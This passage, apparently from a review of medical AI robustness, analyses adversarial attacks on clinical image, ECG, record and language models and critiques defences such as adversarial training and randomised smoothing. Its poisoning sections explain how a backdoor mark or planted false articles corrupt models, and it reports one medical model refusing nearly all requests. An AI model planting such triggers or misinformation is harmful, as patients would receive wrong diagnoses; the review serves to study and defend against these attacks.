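Later attacks target models whose architecture the attacker does not know. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the diseased area, because alterations spread over the whole image are easier to detect. One network outlines the lesion and another generates the perturbation, which the software applies only inside the outline. The generator learns to shift a substitute model's Grad-CAM map as far as possible while preserving the fine texture of the image. Disturbing the features that matter most to one model should also disturb other models that rely on them.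 Li and colleagues report that, on skin and retinal images, the attack transferred better to other models and was better concealed than earlier methods. A change inside the lesion can also alter the evidence a doctor would use, so it is especially important that a clinician checks the altered images.

A single perturbation can also fool a model on many patients' images. The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* describes one fixed pattern that fooled pneumonia models more than 80% of the time. An attacker could compute such a pattern once and add it to every image.

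### Heart tracings and forged scans

Adding a sign pattern to an electrocardiogram makes the line jagged, which a cardiologist would notice. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) therefore used smoothed perturbations to attack a model that detects abnormal rhythms from a single lead. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the model misread 74% of the tracings, while two clinicians mislabelled 1.4%. Han and colleagues could also make new adversarial examples by combining and varying successful ones, so the model's failures were not limited to the examples their search had found.

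They conceded that an attacker would need direct access to the device's data, which is unlikely in practice. Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a signal generator that injects altered heartbeats into the sensor readings. With this method, an attacker doesn't need to edit a file but still has to tamper with the equipment.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) trained a generative network to forge CT scans by adding or removing lung cancers. Three radiologists read 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and called 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. A screening model was wrong about every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

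This attack changes the image more than a small perturbation budget allows, so robustness to faint noise would not stop it. The forged scan does show a tumour, so a model that reports one has read the image correctly. The hospital needs to use data security, not the model, to check that the file is the one the scanner produced.

### Models that combine images and text

A model that reads both a scan and a report might resist an attack on one of them, since the other is intact. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, using 3,999 pairs of chest X-rays and their reports. The model had to label each case as normal or abnormal.

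They combined the inputs in three ways. Early fusion joins the internal features of the image and text networks before classifying. Late fusion trains a small final layer on the two networks' separate outputs. The third method adds the outputs. The table gives the F1 score, where 100 is perfect. The score is high only if the model finds most abnormal cases and most of the cases it flags are abnormal.

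| Attack | Attacked network alone | Early fusion | Late fusion | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Image: one step, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 83 | 79 | 48 |
| Image: PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0 | 91 | 92 | 15 |
| Image: PGD, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 19 | 84 | 4 |
| Text: synonyms | 37 | 50 | 33 | 57 |
| PGD (ε = 0.03) and synonyms | | 13 | 31 | 1 |

Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes models more robust, but the study's design explains part of this result. The text included the radiologist's findings and impression, which often state the answer. A model can then score well while largely ignoring the X-ray, so attacks on the X-ray have little effect. When the attack changed the text, late fusion scored worse than the text network alone.

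The late-fusion model's scores under attack also look too high. PGD with a budget of 0.2 did less damage than a one-step attack with the same budget, and adding an image attack to the synonym attack can raise the model's score (from 33 to 43 with the weaker one-step method). An attacker with more options should never do worse, so stronger attacks on this model probably exist.

The synonym attack replaced words without regard to context and produced sentences such as "The lungs are authorize." A doctor would not write that and might not be able to interpret it, so part of the fall in performance comes from nonsensical text. A fairer test of a combined model would leave out the radiologist's conclusion and use only text available when the model runs, such as the reason for the scan.

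### Plausible changes to a table

Evidence on deliberate attacks is scarcest for models that use health records. None of the studies of conventional methods in Balendran and colleagues' review tested a deliberate attack. Linear models are nevertheless open to attack, as the pixel example shows. Finlayson and colleagues describe a version of these attacks that predates AI, in which a provider picks billing codes that are each truthful but together bring an unusually high payment.

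A table has few inputs, so an attacker cannot combine the effects of thousands of invisible changes. In the earlier creatinine model, a 70-year-old with a creatinine of 100 µmol/L has a log-odds of death of −2.2, or a risk of 10%. Raising the result by 5 µmol/L, which might pass for laboratory error, increases the risk to only 11%. Raising the risk to 20% requires a creatinine of about 141 µmol/L. That result is unremarkable on its own, but it may contradict the rest of the record, including last week's result and the kidney filtration rate that the laboratory calculates from creatinine.

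A test that ignores such links can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model uses weight and body mass index (BMI), with coefficients of +0.10 per kilogram and −0.28 per BMI point. Regression can produce such opposite signs when two inputs carry nearly the same information. For a person 1.70 m tall, 10 kg corresponds to 3.46 BMI points.

| Change to the record | Change in log-odds | Risk, starting from 12% |
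|---|---|---|
| Weight up 10 kg, BMI up 3.46 | 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03 | 12% |
| Weight up 10 kg, BMI down 3.46 | 1.00 + 0.97 = 1.97 | 49% |

The second patient cannot exist, because BMI cannot fall when weight rises and height stays the same. The attack fails if the software recalculates BMI from height and weight. But if the software accepts weight and BMI as entered, an attacker can submit the impossible record, and the 49% result applies in practice.

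The tester should therefore run the attack under both assumptions. For the plausible version, the specification needs to list the columns the attacker can change, their permitted ranges and units, and the links between them. After every change, the test software recalculates derived values, rounds counts to whole numbers and discards combinations that staff would reject. No exact formula connects biologically linked values such as creatinine and urea, so a clinician should review a sample of the altered records.

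PGD does not work on decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester who ran only PGD would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Testing values just either side of the tree's thresholds is more informative. For example, if a split lies at a creatinine of 110, changing 110 to 111 may be enough to alter the prediction.

### Poisoned training data

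In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data used to train the model. The simplest method is to change labels so that the model learns wrong answers. A backdoor is harder to find. For example, an attacker adds training X-rays with a small mark in one corner, all labelled normal, and the model learns to associate the mark with health. It performs well on ordinary test images because none of them has the mark. Later, the attacker puts the mark on a diseased patient's X-ray, and the model reports no disease. In health records, a rare combination of codes could serve as the mark.

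Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) claim in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They add that success depends only on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data, so a larger dataset offers no protection.

The claim rests on less medical evidence than its wording suggests. Abtahi and colleagues cite five papers for the 100 to 500 figure. Judging by their titles, three are about language models and two are about neural networks in general. The idea of a near-constant number comes mainly from a 2025 study of language models, which are covered in the next section. The framework paper's table lists the imaging experiments as laboratory benchmarks, mostly on everyday photographs, with "some medical imaging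 datasets".

Abtahi and colleagues grade the evidence for their eight attack scenarios. None is graded "high", which requires direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. Five are "medium", which means support from related fields, and three are "low". The estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is also expert judgement.

For some backdoors, the number of poisoned images could still matter more than their share of the training data. If no clean image contains the mark, the model learns what the mark means only from the poisoned images. If there are 250 of these, all labelled "normal", then every marked image has that label, whether the training set includes ten thousand clean images or a million. Whether 250 are enough for a given network to learn the mark has to be tested by experiment.

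The argument fails when the trigger is common in clean data, as it is in Abtahi and colleagues' own radiology scenario. In that scenario, 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make a model miss pneumonia in one demographic group. If the group supplies 100,000 of the images, 5,000 of them with pneumonia, and the attacker adds 250 more of the group's pneumonia images labelled normal, then 4.8% of the group's pneumonia images (250 of 5,250) are poisoned. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would lower its estimate for a clear pneumonia from about 100% to about 95%, which would cause few misses.

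The effect of falsified records on a prediction depends on their share of the cases that inform it, which can favour an attacker who targets a small hospital. Suppose a transplant centre contributes 2,000 records, including 200 deaths, to a dataset of 100,000. Recording 100 of those deaths as survivals alters 0.1% of the dataset but halves the centre's apparent death rate. A model that uses the centre as an input would learn the false rate.

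Developers can test the claim on their own models by varying the number and the share of poisoned images separately, for example by adding either 100 or 500 to training sets of 10,000 and 100,000 images. They should report the AUC on clean images and the proportion of marked images that the model misclassifies. A hospital that buys a finished model cannot run this experiment and is unlikely to find a backdoor by ordinary testing unless it knows the mark, so it depends on the supplier's control of the training data.

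### How realistic the attacks are

Doctors, insurers and drug companies could all have a financial motive for such attacks. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a model to confirm each diagnosis before paying, such a doctor could alter the images to get that confirmation. Insurers could alter images to make mild disease look absent, and a drug company could make tumours in a trial look smaller.

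The dermatologist's case also supports the sceptics, since he needed no adversarial examples. Someone who can edit an image in the archive can often edit the report or swap the file too. Finlayson and colleagues reply that medical images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial example keeps the patient's own anatomy and would pass that check. Adversarial examples are therefore attractive only where such checks exist and simpler fraud has become risky.

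The attacks require different kinds of access. For PGD, the attacker needs digital access to the particular image before the model processes it. A patch can be used without that access, and Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor attaching one to the camera lens. Poisoning requires only a routine role in collecting training data, which many hospital staff have.

*Jekyll (2021)*, a paper on forged medical images, raises another objection. Radiologists still look at the images, and an X-ray altered to make a model report disease still looks healthy to them. This objection is strong when software only assists a radiologist. It is weaker for borderline images, on which specialists disagree anyway, and it does not apply when no human reads the image. The FDA authorised the first diagnostic system that works without a human reader, for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018.

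None of these studies documents a real attack on a clinical model that harmed a patient. Finlayson and colleagues call their examples hypothetical, and Abtahi and colleagues say that their scenarios are not documented incidents. A successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, so the data support neither the claim that attacks are fanciful nor the claim that they are inevitable.

Some researchers recommend worst-case tests even if no one ever attacks the model. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, use adversarial examples to find cases where a model may fail, and point out that this costs far less than collecting and labelling a more varied test set. Joel and colleagues offer some evidence for this idea. When they removed the 20% of images whose predictions flipped with the smallest perturbations, accuracy on the remaining clean images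 rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammography and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. Calculated from these figures, the removed images accounted for about 39%, 33% and 85% of the models' errors on clean images, respectively.

Ranking images by how close their predicted risk is to 50% might have found the same images without an attack. In a linear model, this ranking is identical to ranking by the smallest budget that flips the prediction, because that budget is the absolute value of the log-odds divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The two rankings can differ for a deep network, so a tester should show that the attack finds errors that ranking by predicted risk misses.

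A model can fail a worst-case test and still work in everyday use. The linear model at the start of this section fails under attack, but random noise barely changes its output. To check whether a weakness matters without an attacker, a tester can use two X-rays of the same patient taken minutes apart and see whether the predictions that flipped under the smallest attack budgets also differ between the two images.

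## Errors and planted falsehoods in clinical language models

When testers alter an X-ray, the perturbation budget ε limits how much each pixel can change. With a limit of 2/255, they can usually assume that the image still shows the same disease. Text has no equivalent limit, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the medical meaning has changed. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the finding, while rewriting a whole message in a more anxious tone may leave every medical fact intact. Testers therefore have to show that each edit to a text leaves the right clinical answer unchanged.

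As with altered X-rays, clinicians can check this by reading the edited messages without the originals, and the tester discards any edit that changes the clinicians' advice. If they check a sample of 100 edited messages and find no changes in advice, the true share of edits that change it could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper bound), which is a lot if the model changes its own advice in only 5–10% of cases.

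A few edits, such as swapping a drug's brand and generic names, are guaranteed to be safe because they do not change what the patient takes. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 550 common drugs that pairs each brand name with one generic name.

### One message, six kinds of edit

Suppose a patient writes to a hospital's chatbot: "I'm 58 and take warfarin. I hit my head on a cupboard this morning but feel fine. Can I stay at home?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, so a knock on the head is more likely to cause bleeding inside the skull. The right answer is that a clinician should examine the patient today. The table gives invented results for a model that answers each version 20 times.

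| Edit | Example | Right answer | Right answers in 20 runs | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Be seen today | 18 | 82% |
| Typing errors | "warfrin", "cubpoard" | Be seen today | 18 | 82% |
| Changed tone | "Sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing" | Be seen today | 14 | 66% |
| Irrelevant detail | "My sister is visiting this week" | Be seen today | 17 | 78% |
| Reordered options | "Stay at home" comes first in a list of choices | Be seen today | 16 | 74% |
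| False statement | "My neighbour says warfarin prevents bleeding" | Be seen today | 8 | 42% |
| Omitted fact | No mention of warfarin | Ask about blood thinners | 2 | Not scored |

Accuracy is the share of runs with the right answer. Agreement, which measures consistency, is the chance that a random run on the original message and a random run on the edited one give the same advice. If the only replies are "be seen today" and "stay at home", agreement for the changed tone is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the runs disagree 34% of the time. Two runs on the original message already disagree 18% of the time, so the tone accounts for the other 16 points. A tester who did not rerun the original would attribute all 34 points to the tone.

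A model can have high agreement and still give bad advice. One that always told this patient to stay at home would have 100% agreement and 0% accuracy. In a test with many patients, accuracy can also stay the same when the advice changes. If typing errors in 100 patients' messages make 6 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, 12 patients get different advice but accuracy does not change.

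Tests that omit a fact need separate scoring because the omission changes the right answer. If the warfarin is left out, a good reply includes a question about blood thinners before any reassurance, and a model that gives the same advice as before fails. When options are reordered, the tester should compare the text of the chosen option, since its letter changes. For false statements, the tester should also record whether the reply corrects the falsehood.

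### Tone, typing and layout

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some were Reddit posts, and others came with cancer histories that GPT-4 had generated. The team tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med 20B, a medical model. Newer models have superseded all four.

The researchers ran each message three times and classified the replies by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should manage the problem at home. They subtracted the changes that came from rerunning the original message. The table gives the remaining changes for the home-care question, in percentage points.

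| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
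| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only messages for which the team had a clinician's answer, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models wrongly withheld care more often even though overall accuracy did not change, so a test that measured only accuracy would not have detected the problem.

Rewriting the messages in dramatic language had the largest effect, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B did the rewriting, which made the messages 10–15% longer, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Even so, a patient who describes pain more dramatically may be giving information about its severity. Capitals and extra spaces add no such information, so the smaller changes in those rows are better evidence of a fault.

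Swapping the patient's gender can also change the right answer. The team removed conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but one example message comes from a 55-year-old woman with a possible irregular heartbeat who asks about medicine to prevent strokes. A widely used stroke risk score for that condition counts female sex as a risk factor, so a clinician would need to check whether a man should get the same advice.

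Gourabathina and colleagues also edited 1,333 exam-style cases and had the models diagnose them, in some settings through a simulated conversation. Every edit lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every setting. Oddly, capitals, typing errors and a change of gender all had about the same effect, and a shared processing step could be responsible. Passing the original text through the same software without editing it would test this.

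Later work covers more kinds of edit. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tests how patients' framing of a question affects the answer, and *CLEAR* (2026) reports that noise and ambiguity make medical language models less reliable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how non-clinical edits affect models and people, which is useful because a doctor's advice may also depend on the patient's tone.

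### One false recommendation in a clinical note

False statements are a harder test, because the model has to contradict its input. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) reports a large test of this kind. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The journal's editorial, in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

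*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a test of language models on three sets of text. For the first, two physicians took real discharge notes and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One note, for example, told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. For the second, physicians picked 140 health myths from more than 760 forum posts. The third consisted of 300 short cases written by physicians. The team first asked each model neutrally to identify false medical information, then repeated the request with ten framings based on logical fallacies.

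HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports 158,000 neutral prompts, or 7,900 per model. With ten more framings and two questions per prompt (whether the text contained misinformation and whether it contained a fallacy), the total is about 3.48 million. These prompts reuse the same false claims many times, so they amount to far fewer than 3.48 million independent tests.

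The table gives the share of false claims that the models accepted. The figures for the last two rows come from Science-Based Medicine.

| Prompt | Texts | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | All | 31.7% |
| Neutral | Discharge notes | 46.1% |
| Neutral | Social media | 8.9% |
| Many people support the claim | All | 11.9% |
| A senior clinician endorses the claim | All | 35% |
| Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | All | 34% |

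The overall rate of 31.7% depends on the mix of texts. The physician-written cases also had a low acceptance rate. If that rate was about 9%, discharge notes made up roughly 60% of the neutral prompts, and weighting the three kinds of text equally would have lowered the overall rate to about 21%. For a hospital that wants to summarise discharge notes, the 46.1% rate for those notes is more relevant than the overall rate.

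In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt attributes the gap between notes and forum posts to clinical language, which models seem to accept more readily. But the two sets also contained different falsehoods. The forum posts repeated common myths, which were probably corrected many times in the training data, while the physicians invented the errors in the notes, some of them subtle, such as advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests. Writing the same false claim both as a discharge instruction and as a forum post would isolate the effect of style.

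The framings are a better test of phrasing because they apply to the same claims. But the example prompts that Science-Based Medicine quotes differ in more than the endorsement. The neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains incorrect information, while the senior-clinician prompt asks whether it is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject claims under the first wording and accept them under the second. This could explain the small rise from about 32% to 35%. The 20-point fall when many people supposedly support the claim is too large to explain so easily, and may occur because models have learned to associate such phrases with misinformation.

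Acceptance also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, averaged more than 45%, while those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Medical models did worse than general ones, although size could explain part of this if they were also smaller. OpenAI and Meta have since released successors to GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which was also tested, so these rates are not estimates for today's leading models.

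The medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the false recommendations because it refused almost every request. A test should therefore also include true recommendations, to detect models that reject everything. Given 100 true and 100 false recommendations, such a model would accept none of the false ones but would also reject all 100 true ones.

### False text in the training data

A model can also learn planted falsehoods during training. This attack resembles the poisoning of image models, but the attacker may only need to post false articles online, where developers collect training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*).

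The researchers used the Pile, a popular public training set. TechSpot's *Medical misinformation AI training data poses significant risks* reports that they had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen medical topic with these articles, and trained models on the result. The models gave more harmful answers about that topic and about unrelated medical subjects.

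The team then looked for the smallest share of misinformation that caused harm. Even when it made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. In a training set of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.001% is one million tokens, or several long books. The experiment varied the share of false text, so it does not show whether the share or the absolute number of false articles matters more.

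The 7% is hard to judge without a clean model's error rate. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a 4.8% increase in harmful content when 0.001% of the data was vaccine misinformation. If both figures describe the same models, the effect would be large only if the increase is in percentage points, which would mean a clean model was wrong in about 2% of answers. A relative increase would put the clean model's error rate at nearly 7%.

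The results come from research models trained on altered copies of the Pile, and they do not show that any commercial model contains planted falsehoods. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, writes that the researchers injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which is misleading because outsiders cannot change the data on which a company has already trained its model.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* explains that tests such as MedQA and PubMedQA measure knowledge and reasoning but do not screen for misinformation. The poisoned topics probably also make up too little of each benchmark to change the score much. If 5 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines, getting all 5 wrong lowers the score by at most half a percentage point. Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal a harmful remark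 in an otherwise correct free-text answer. Finding such errors requires many open-ended questions on each high-risk topic, and clinicians who read the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Alber and colleagues proposed software that flags possible misinformation by comparing the medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In their simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models.

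The usefulness of such a check also depends on how many correct replies it flags. Suppose 70 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The check would catch about 64 and miss 6. If it also flagged 10% of the 930 harmless replies, staff would have to review 93 false alarms, more than the real errors it found. A graph also misses harmful advice that states no false fact. "You can stay at home" would be dangerous for the patient on warfarin, but it contains no false relationship between a drug and a disease.

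In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that either malicious instructions or malicious fine-tuning (further training) could make models give harmful medical advice. The fine-tuning barely changed the models' benchmark scores.

### Whether written reasoning is a stable explanation

Many language models give reasons with their advice, but clinicians should not assume that these reasons are a stable explanation. The medical studies from 2025 and 2026 described here offer little support for that assumption and some evidence against it. When extra spaces changed the advice in Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment, any reasons for the old advice did not fit the new advice, even though nothing about the patient had changed.

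Chen, Gao and colleagues found that models often complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A model may therefore explain correctly in one conversation that a brand name and a generic name refer to the same drug, then write a text in another that treats them as different drugs, so its explanations are a poor predictor of its behaviour.

Omar and colleagues also asked models whether a prompt contained a logical fallacy, and the models wrongly said yes for up to 62% of neutral prompts. Asking about a fallacy may have encouraged them to report one. The study also relied on the models' text outputs, so it could not show whether a model rejected a claim after checking it or out of caution.

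None of these studies measured how much the reasons change while the advice stays the same. A tester could measure this with the 18 correct replies to the warfarin message. Clinicians would list the facts that each reply gives as reasons. For each pair of replies, the tester would then divide the number of facts that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If one reply cites warfarin and age, and another cites warfarin and the blow to the head, they share one of three facts, or 33%. The tester would repeat the comparison with edited messages, using the result from reruns as the baseline.

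Reasons that stay similar from one run to the next can still be incomplete. In the invented example, an apologetic tone reduced the number of correct replies from 18 to 14. If none of the replies mentioned the tone, the written reasons left out something that had influenced the advice. The deletion test that Afolabi and colleagues used would not find this omission, because it only removes reasons the model has written down. To find it, the tester has to change the tone and see whether the advice changes.

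## Defences for predictions and how to test them

Developers can defend a model against deliberately altered inputs by retraining it, by cleaning the inputs, or by rejecting inputs that look altered. Retraining has the best evidence in the clinical studies so far. Several other defences looked better than they were because the attacks used to test them were weak.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

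min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner part finds the change within the budget ε that increases the loss most, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer part adjusts the model to reduce the loss on those altered images, which keep their correct labels. The model's weak points change during training, so the software has to generate new examples for every update.

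Adversarial training takes longer than standard training because a ten-step attack adds ten passes through the network to each update. *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training* reports about 43 hours of adversarial training on small everyday images, compared with 11 hours of standard training.

The usual cost in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) arises because some useful evidence is too faint to survive an attack. Suppose a pneumonia model can use two independent signs. An opacity makes one region of the lung brighter by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation between patients of 0.067. A faint texture makes another region brighter by only 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.004. An attacker with a budget of 2/255, or about 0.008, darkens the images of sick patients and brightens those of healthy ones. The difference in opacity shrinks from 0.1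 to 0.084, but the difference in texture reverses, from 0.004 to −0.012. The earlier AUC formula then gives:

| Model uses | AUC, clean images | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and texture | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Opacity only | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Adversarial training moves the model from the first row towards the second. The model stops using the texture, which was real evidence of disease, and its AUC on ordinary patients falls by 0.04.

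In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this loss of performance. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using averages from the training images. These averages differ between clean and altered images, so the team gave each kind its own normalisation layers and shared all other weights. With one set of these layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on two small datasets, of knee MRI and lung CT, and lowered it less on a dataset of 191,027 chest X-rays. With two sets, they found no significant difference in AUC from standard training on any of the three datasets.

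That result is weaker than it sounds because the main X-ray test could have missed a sizeable loss. The test had only 202 images, and the team counted a difference as significant only at P < 0.001. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model with two sets did slightly worse than the standard one for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

The clean accuracy was measured with the layers for real images and the robustness with the layers for altered ones, but the images that hospital software receives are not labelled as real or altered. A fair test would measure both with the same layers.

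Six radiologists also rated the models' saliency maps on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease), using 100 images of each type. The average rating rose from about 0.5 with standard training to between 2.2 and 2.7 with two sets of layers. These ratings measure the maps' plausibility to radiologists, not their faithfulness to the models.

More recently, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, compared ways of training a model observer. This is a program that judges CT image quality in place of a human reader so that a hospital can choose a suitable radiation dose. Adding adversarial examples made in advance did not improve robustness. Generating them during training cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction,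 from 52% to 7%. Performance on clean images did not change significantly.

The images showed plastic cylinders in a plastic block, not patients, so the model may have had few faint clues to lose. The attack also looks weak, because it fooled the undefended model only 52% of the time, while the cruder one-step attack succeeded 75% of the time. A search with no upper limit on the change should eventually succeed on almost every image, so some of the 7% may reflect searches that stopped too early. The one-step attack almost never fooled the retrained model at budgets up to about 0.01, but it succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1.

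Balli and colleagues used a training method from the paper that introduced the one-step attack, but they did not test it against PGD. Training on one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, the problem addressed in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*. The model learns to resist one-step attacks but suddenly loses its resistance to PGD.

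### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better attack may succeed where PGD failed. Randomised smoothing, which *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) credits to Cohen and colleagues, does offer one. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and lets the model vote. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the procedure:

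1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to a small number of copies and note the model's most common answer.
2. Repeat with many more copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit p for the answer's true frequency.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the answer with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the AUC formula. For example, 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The certified radius is the distance from the image within which the vote is proven not to change. Distance is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

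With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A change of 2/255 in every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image has a length of 224 × 2/255 = 1.76, so the certificate does not cover it. If the attacker changes every pixel equally, the certificate covers only about 0.66/255 per pixel, which is less than one grey level. It does cover larger changes in a few pixels, such as a change of 0.1 in each of 33 pixels.

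Running more copies increases the radius only slowly. The table shows the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, when every copy gives the same answer.

| Noisy copies | p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Even if 100,000 runs all agree, the certified radius is well below 1.76. More noise would raise it to 1.76, but at p = 0.99 the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.76, about three quarters of the whole brightness range. That much noise would hide most findings on an X-ray.

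*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the answer needs only a few copies, while the certificate needs more. A hospital might therefore certify a set of test images in advance and use a quick vote over a few copies of each patient's image. The certificates would apply only to the test images, because each image needs its own.

The method needs only a model's outputs, so a hospital could apply it to software it has bought. But a model trained without noisy images usually makes poor predictions on them, so developers normally add noise during training. For software that outlines a tumour, the vote takes place at each pixel. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a version that gives no answer for pixels without a strong enough majority, which can leave gaps in the outline.

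A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. If a model misses a pneumothorax in nearly every noisy copy, its wrong prediction receives a large certified radius. The useful measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the vote is both correct and certified to the required distance.

### Cleaning the input

Adversarial noise is often fine-grained, so blurring or compressing an image might remove it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with adversarial training. It also introduces an attack that redraws the whole X-ray with an image generator, adjusting the generator's text input until the classifier fails. The table gives the AUC for a network that scored 0.80 on clean images.

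| Defence | One-step attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Blurring | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Training with 50% adversarial images | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Training with 75% adversarial images | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Cleaning barely helped, and the best training method recovered only about a third of the AUC lost to PGD. One likely reason is that Pal and colleagues added pre-generated adversarial images to the training set, the approach that gave Balli and colleagues no gain.

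The redrawn images were the hardest to defend against, but this may be partly an artefact. In the test with several diseases, the clinician's reading stayed the same for only 73.8% of the redrawn images. Some of the others may show a different disease, so a model that changed its answer for those would be correct.

Newer cleaning methods work on a model's internal representation of the image. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They simulated federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates while patient data stay on site. One defence, Test-Time Counter-Attack, detects images whose representation is suspiciously stable under noise and pushes that representation away from its starting point. The other, CLIPure, moves the representation towards those typical of clean images.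 Predictions took about 1.2 times as long with Test-Time Counter-Attack and about 1.8 times as long with CLIPure.

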